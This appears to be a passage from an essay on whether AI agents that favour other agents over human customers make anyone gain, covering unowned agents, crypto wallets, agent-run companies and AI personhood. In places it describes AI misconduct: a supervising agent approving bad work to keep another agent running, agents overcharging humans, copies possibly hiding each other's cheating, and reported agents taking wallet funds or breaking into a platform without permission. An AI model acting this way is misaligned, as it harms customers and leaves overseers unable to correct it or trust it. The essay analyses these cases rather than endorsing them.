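The rivalry between Ben and Chloe doesn't explain who got the bicycle, though the defender could leave the developer out and call that rivalry the real conflict. Both of them wanted the bicycle, but their rivalry existed before the bias. If Ben had sent an agent and Chloe had written her own messages, he would have got it. Ana's agent was responding to the label, and Chloe's gain doesn't explain why.

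The developer answerable for a model's favouritism can also benefit from it. If copies of a model reached agreement with each other more often than with other agents, people would have a reason to choose whichever model was already popular, and its developer would gain customers. If copies only gave each other discounts, this effect would be much weaker, because users who both buy and sell would give away about as much as they received.

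In other cases, no person gains. Kahn reports that companies are beginning to use AI agents to supervise other agents. Suppose a company builds both agents itself, and the supervisor approves bad work to keep the other agent in operation. The company is left with the bad work, and no supplier, customer or employee benefits. The claimant condition therefore fails, even though both agents have an owner. If the supervisor acted on the same disposition to protect a human employee, that person would gain by keeping a salary.

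## Agents without an owner

Nobody gained when the supervising agent approved bad work, but the company that owned both agents could have fixed them. Some agents might not have an owner.

Suppose such an agent translates documents for money. Ben would pay up to $200 to have a manual translated, and the job costs the agent $100 in computing, which leaves $100 to divide, as with the bicycle. The agent charges AI customers $150 but asks Ben for $170 because he is human, and he pays. Ben loses the same $20 as before, but this time no one in Ana's position collects it. If no human is entitled to what the agent gains, the claimant condition fails, and we can't describe Ben's loss as another person's advantage.

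### Owning, controlling and benefiting

We usually expect an agent's owner to direct it and receive what it earns. But someone can have any two of ownership, control and benefit without the third.

Suppose a company goes bankrupt and a former employee still has the password to its sales agent. She tells the agent what to sell and keeps the money, although it belongs to the company's creditors. She controls the agent and benefits from it without owning it.

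Some owners give up control on purpose. Engineers can run an agent in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's administrator can't inspect or alter. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of decentralised agents, many of which run this way. A developer described an agent whose makers couldn't get into its email account. Part of the appeal is that people trust an agent more with their money if no human can steal the money. An owner could give up control in this way and still collect the agent's earnings.

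Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, considered an arrangement for his chatbot Truth Terminal that would roughly separate ownership and control from benefit. The bot became famous in 2024 for its strange Twitter posts and the cryptocurrency its admirers gave it. Hu and colleagues report that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the bot's assets, with trustees to guide its development. The trustees would own the money and supervise the bot, but they normally couldn't spend the money on themselves.

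*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) borrows a related distinction from political theory between authority, which is a recognised right to do something, and control, which may rest on force or technical means alone. The former employee controls the sales agent but has no authority over it. An owner who has locked an agent inside a chip may have authority over it but no means of controlling it.

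An agent is unowned only if no person or organisation is entitled to its gains or answerable for its acts. An agent that nobody is watching may therefore still have an owner.

### Where the $70 goes

Suppose Felix set up the translation agent as a side business and then died, and it still takes jobs and pays its bills. Someone probably still owns the agent, because Felix's heirs inherit his business, and if he has none, his property normally goes to the state. The heirs or the state are entitled to the $70 even if they have never heard of the agent. They can collect the money if it is in a bank account, but if it is in a cryptocurrency wallet and only the agent has the key, nobody receives it for now.

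Other agents could hold funds and pay for their own computing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. After these costs, $70 of Ben's payment remains, and who gets it depends on the wallet. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. The agent may share a wallet with its developer, keep everything in its own wallet, or have its own wallet but pass on a fraction of any surplus above a set balance. The table assumes that this balance has been reached and that the fraction is half.

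| Arrangement | Developer's share of the $70 | Developer's share of the $20 from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wallet | $70 | $20 |
| Own wallet, half of surplus passed on | $35 | $10 |
| Own wallet only | $0 | $0 |

Qu and colleagues expect that the first arrangements to appear will be those that pay developers, because developers have more reason to build them. If so, most early self-funding agents would have a human claimant, even if no human directed their deals.

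In the last row, the agent controls the $70 but may not own it. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a blockchain system for agents, notes that today's agents cannot own assets or enter binding agreements. One way around this is to let the agent act through a company. A *limited liability company*, or LLC, has owners, called members, who aren't personally responsible for its debts. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that existing law lets software exercise many of a legal person's powers through an LLC. In his proposal, a person forms the company, adopts an agreement that binds it to do whatever the software decides, and then withdraws, leaving no members.

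The $70 then belongs to the company. Its creditors and the tax authorities may have claims on some of it, but no person is entitled to the rest.

Bayern (2019) later asked whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The two hardly differ in who controls them, because thousands of people will almost never agree on anything. But members without control may still be entitled to the profits. Ben would have lost out to no one if the company had no members, but if it had 7,000 with equal shares, he would have lost out to 7,000 people, each with a claim to one cent of the $70.

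It is unclear whether such a company would survive a challenge. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because the state's rules require various "human touches". Her objection doesn't fully address Bayern's proposal, in which a human starts the company and then leaves. Bayern also points out that if one jurisdiction permits such companies, they can probably operate in others.

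Finally, a copy of a model might run outside anyone's authority. Its developer might still have legal rights in the model, and people it had cheated might have claims on its money, but nobody would have authorised its deals or be able to collect the proceeds. The copy would keep the $70 until it spent the money. If the copy had welfare and not just goals, it could gain from Ben's loss, and the conflict would be between a human and an AI system. If it had no welfare, Ben would have lost $20 and nobody would have gained.

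### Isn't somebody paid for the computing?

Every agent runs on hardware that belongs to someone, but owning the hardware doesn't necessarily give that person a claim. In the example, a computing company receives $100 for the translation. It would have received the same $100 if Ben had paid $150, so it gains nothing from the bias.

The agent might spend the extra $20 on more computing. The company then receives $20 but has to supply the computing. If its profit margin is 10%, its owners gain $2. If Ana had spent her extra $20 on groceries, we wouldn't conclude that Ben's real conflict was with her grocer.

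The argument is stronger if the agent can buy computing from only one company. That company could charge almost $170 for the computing behind Ben's job but less than $150 for the same computing behind an AI customer's job, because at higher prices the agent would make a loss. Nearly all the gains from the bias would then go to the company's owners, and the claimant condition would hold. With many competing suppliers, none could charge so much.

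Whoever pays an agent's bills may also get nothing in return. If Felix's credit card kept paying for the servers while the agent's earnings went into a wallet his heirs couldn't open, his estate would lose money on every job. Paying for an agent doesn't mean directing it, either. Felix's heirs might find the server payments on his statement without knowing what the agent did, let alone what it charged humans.

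*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two technologies, points out that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since operators can still shut down the models or servers it relies on. But the fact that the companies supplying the computing could stop the overcharging doesn't mean they chose it, just as a developer that could have removed a bias didn't necessarily choose that bias.

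### Do unowned agents exist yet?

Many agents have a reputation for independence. Hu and colleagues write that people have deployed thousands of agents on decentralised networks, with a total market value of $10 billion in December 2024. But they found that these agents were decentralised to very different degrees. One developer told them that most would collapse if someone cut off their data or their access to outside services. Another said that someone else had launched the coin associated with their agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible".

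Truth Terminal also had more human help than its reputation suggests. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a coin its fans launched peaked at a valuation of $1 billion. Hu and colleagues describe the bot as managing its own wallet. But IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia and not the strongest source, quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, which fits his plan for a trust. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* likewise describes the bot as having only limited autonomy to post. Walker, in *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*, presents it as seeking legal rights, which it probably wouldn't need if it could already own its fortune. Besides whoever controlled the wallet, people who bought the fans' coin early and sold near the peak also made money.

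Another project, Spore.fun, hosts agents that raise money by issuing their own coins. Hu and Rong write that even the people who deploy these agents can't shut them down unilaterally. Yet one of the developers told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch that stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. People had therefore decided in advance when an agent would stop.

Recent cases have clearer owners. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent named Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff. The shop tests how much of a business AI can manage. Managing it doesn't entitle Luna to the profits, any more than it would entitle a human manager.

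*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed tokens to test a trading app and took them from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value. OpenAI hadn't authorised the spending, but it still owned the model and would be accountable for what it did.

The same was true when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face the following month. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on unowned agents, calls these agents rogue but not sovereign, because they still ran on OpenAI's computers and somebody could have shut them down.

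None of these agents was strictly unowned, and the surveys suggest that such agents are at most very rare. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents, which fund, maintain and adapt themselves without human involvement, were currently absent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sorted projects that combine agents and blockchains into categories, and the category containing self-funding agents was among the emptiest. An unowned agent might also escape notice, so the true number could be slightly above zero.

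Money was one obstacle. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model all week would cost about $168, so an agent with the same income would have about $32 left for other expenses. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents successfully completed only 2.5% of freelance projects.

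Models have improved so much since then that the 2.5% is weak evidence about today's agents. According to Hyperdimensional, the best current models may already have the abilities needed to support themselves, and some well-resourced people say they intend to release ownerless agents deliberately. I wouldn't expect these agents to stay rare just because they are rare now.

### Who answers, and who collects?

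The usual legal reply is that someone is always responsible for an agent's acts. Courts generally treat a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and they can hold its developer liable for defects. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues warn that harm becomes harder to trace to a particular person once an agent has run and changed for a long time without supervision.

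The liable party need not be the one who gained, as with the developer that compensated Ben for the bicycle. If a court ordered Felix's estate to refund Ben's $20, the agent would still have the $70.

Another option is for the law to hold the agent itself responsible. In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue that legal personhood for AI would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". Their main worry is that it would be hard to hold an "electronic person" to account when it violated someone's rights, and they think this outweighs any moral interest that personhood might protect. Joanna Bryson has also argued that people should regard robots as servants they own.

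Personhood could also make an owned agent look unowned. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability. Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner could divide a business among many of them with very little money in each. Suppose an owner has $100,000 and creates 100 entities with $1,000 each. If one of them causes $50,000 of harm, the victims can recover at most $1,000. The owner keeps the other $99,000 and collects the profits from all the entities in good years. Ben would think he was dealing with an independent machine, but its owner would be taking his money, as the reduction implies.

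Zucca adds that many such entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm across all of them at once. A bias against human customers could be such a defect. The model's developer would be best placed to prevent it, but under current rules bears only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in its model.

Delaware is considering a form of company that would raise some of these problems. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill from June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, which an AI agent would manage within a supervised trial. Quinn reported in November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. In Fortune (2026), supporters argue that such a company would make an agent's conduct traceable because the company could hold property and be sued. Spotlight Delaware reports that the attraction for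 businesses would be a liability shield.

Unlike Bayern's company, Delaware's would have exactly one member, either a person or an organisation. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, the member would have to keep enough money in the company, and could lose the liability shield by failing to do so or by using the company for fraud.

The profits would belong to the member, so the claimant condition would hold if the agent charged Ben $170. But Ben might have trouble finding out who gained, because the bill would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

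Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho and Utah already have laws against granting AI legal personhood. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel plans a bill confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) also oppose AI personhood and recommend keeping AI under the control of natural persons.

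A law like this may stop the translation agent from owning the $70, but it doesn't determine who does own it. A legislature could give the money to the state or return it to customers. Qu and colleagues suggest letting authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, while keeping people liable if they materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it. Seizing the $70 for the public would give the money a human claimant, but only after Ben was overcharged, and the public would have had no part in overcharging him.

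Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and powerful AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, as companies can. Both sides could then gain from many small trades over a long period, and so would have something to lose from a fight. According to a summary from the Institute for Law & AI, the law would govern such systems directly rather than through human intermediaries.

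In the translation deal, suppose Ben and the agent could each seize $500 from the other, which would end their trading. If there is a probability d of another deal after each one, a side that gets x dollars a deal can expect x/(1 − d) from trading. The agent, at $70 a deal, does better to trade if d is above 86%, but Ben, at $30, does so only if d is above 94%. With an even split, the threshold would be 90% for both. If d were 92%, both would do better to trade under an even split, but under the biased split Ben would do better to seize the money. Rights to trade may therefore prevent conflict less reliably if the terms are bad for humans.

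### Would unowned agents side with each other?

Salib and Goldstein's dilemma has humans on one side and AI systems on the other. In an ordinary market, unowned agents would also compete with each other. Suppose two of them can translate Ben's manual, and the computing would cost either one $100. If one asks for $170, the other can win the job by asking for $165, and the first can then offer $160. If Ben can compare offers and the agents don't collude, the price should fall until it barely covers the computing, and Ben will get almost all of the $100 gain from the trade.

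Hyperdimensional predicts that competition will similarly push agents' pay in online gig work down to a "subsistence" level. At that level, an agent that turned Ben down at $110 to keep prices high for other agents might not be able to pay for its computing the next day.

Low prices would suit Ben as a customer but not people who translate for a living. A human translator who needs $120 for the job would lose it to an agent that can do it for $100, even if the agent had no bias. Qu and colleagues expect this pressure on wages wherever work divides into standard digital tasks. They also note that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through online platforms. If an unowned agent paid its workers as little as it could, they would have no human employer to blame.

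Unowned agents could compete with each other and still share some interests. All of them would gain from a right to hold property and lose from a law that let officials seize their funds, just as rival airlines all lose from a tax on flights. But not all AI systems would share these interests. Ana's agent passes its gains to her, so it would have no use for property of its own. Humans might also disagree about unowned agents. Human translators might welcome a ban on them because they are the cheapest competitors, while Ben might oppose it because he likes cheap translations. The dispute would then have humans on both sides, and the unowned agents would side with some of them.

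The law could also give copies of a model a reason to care about each other. Hyperdimensional argues that every agent should have a lasting identity, so that authorities can exclude criminal agents from the legal economy while law-abiding ones continue to trade. The essay considers punishing all the unowned copies of a model for crimes that some of them commit. Each copy would then have a stake in how the others behaved, and might report a copy that cheated customers or help hide the cheating so that they could all stay in business.
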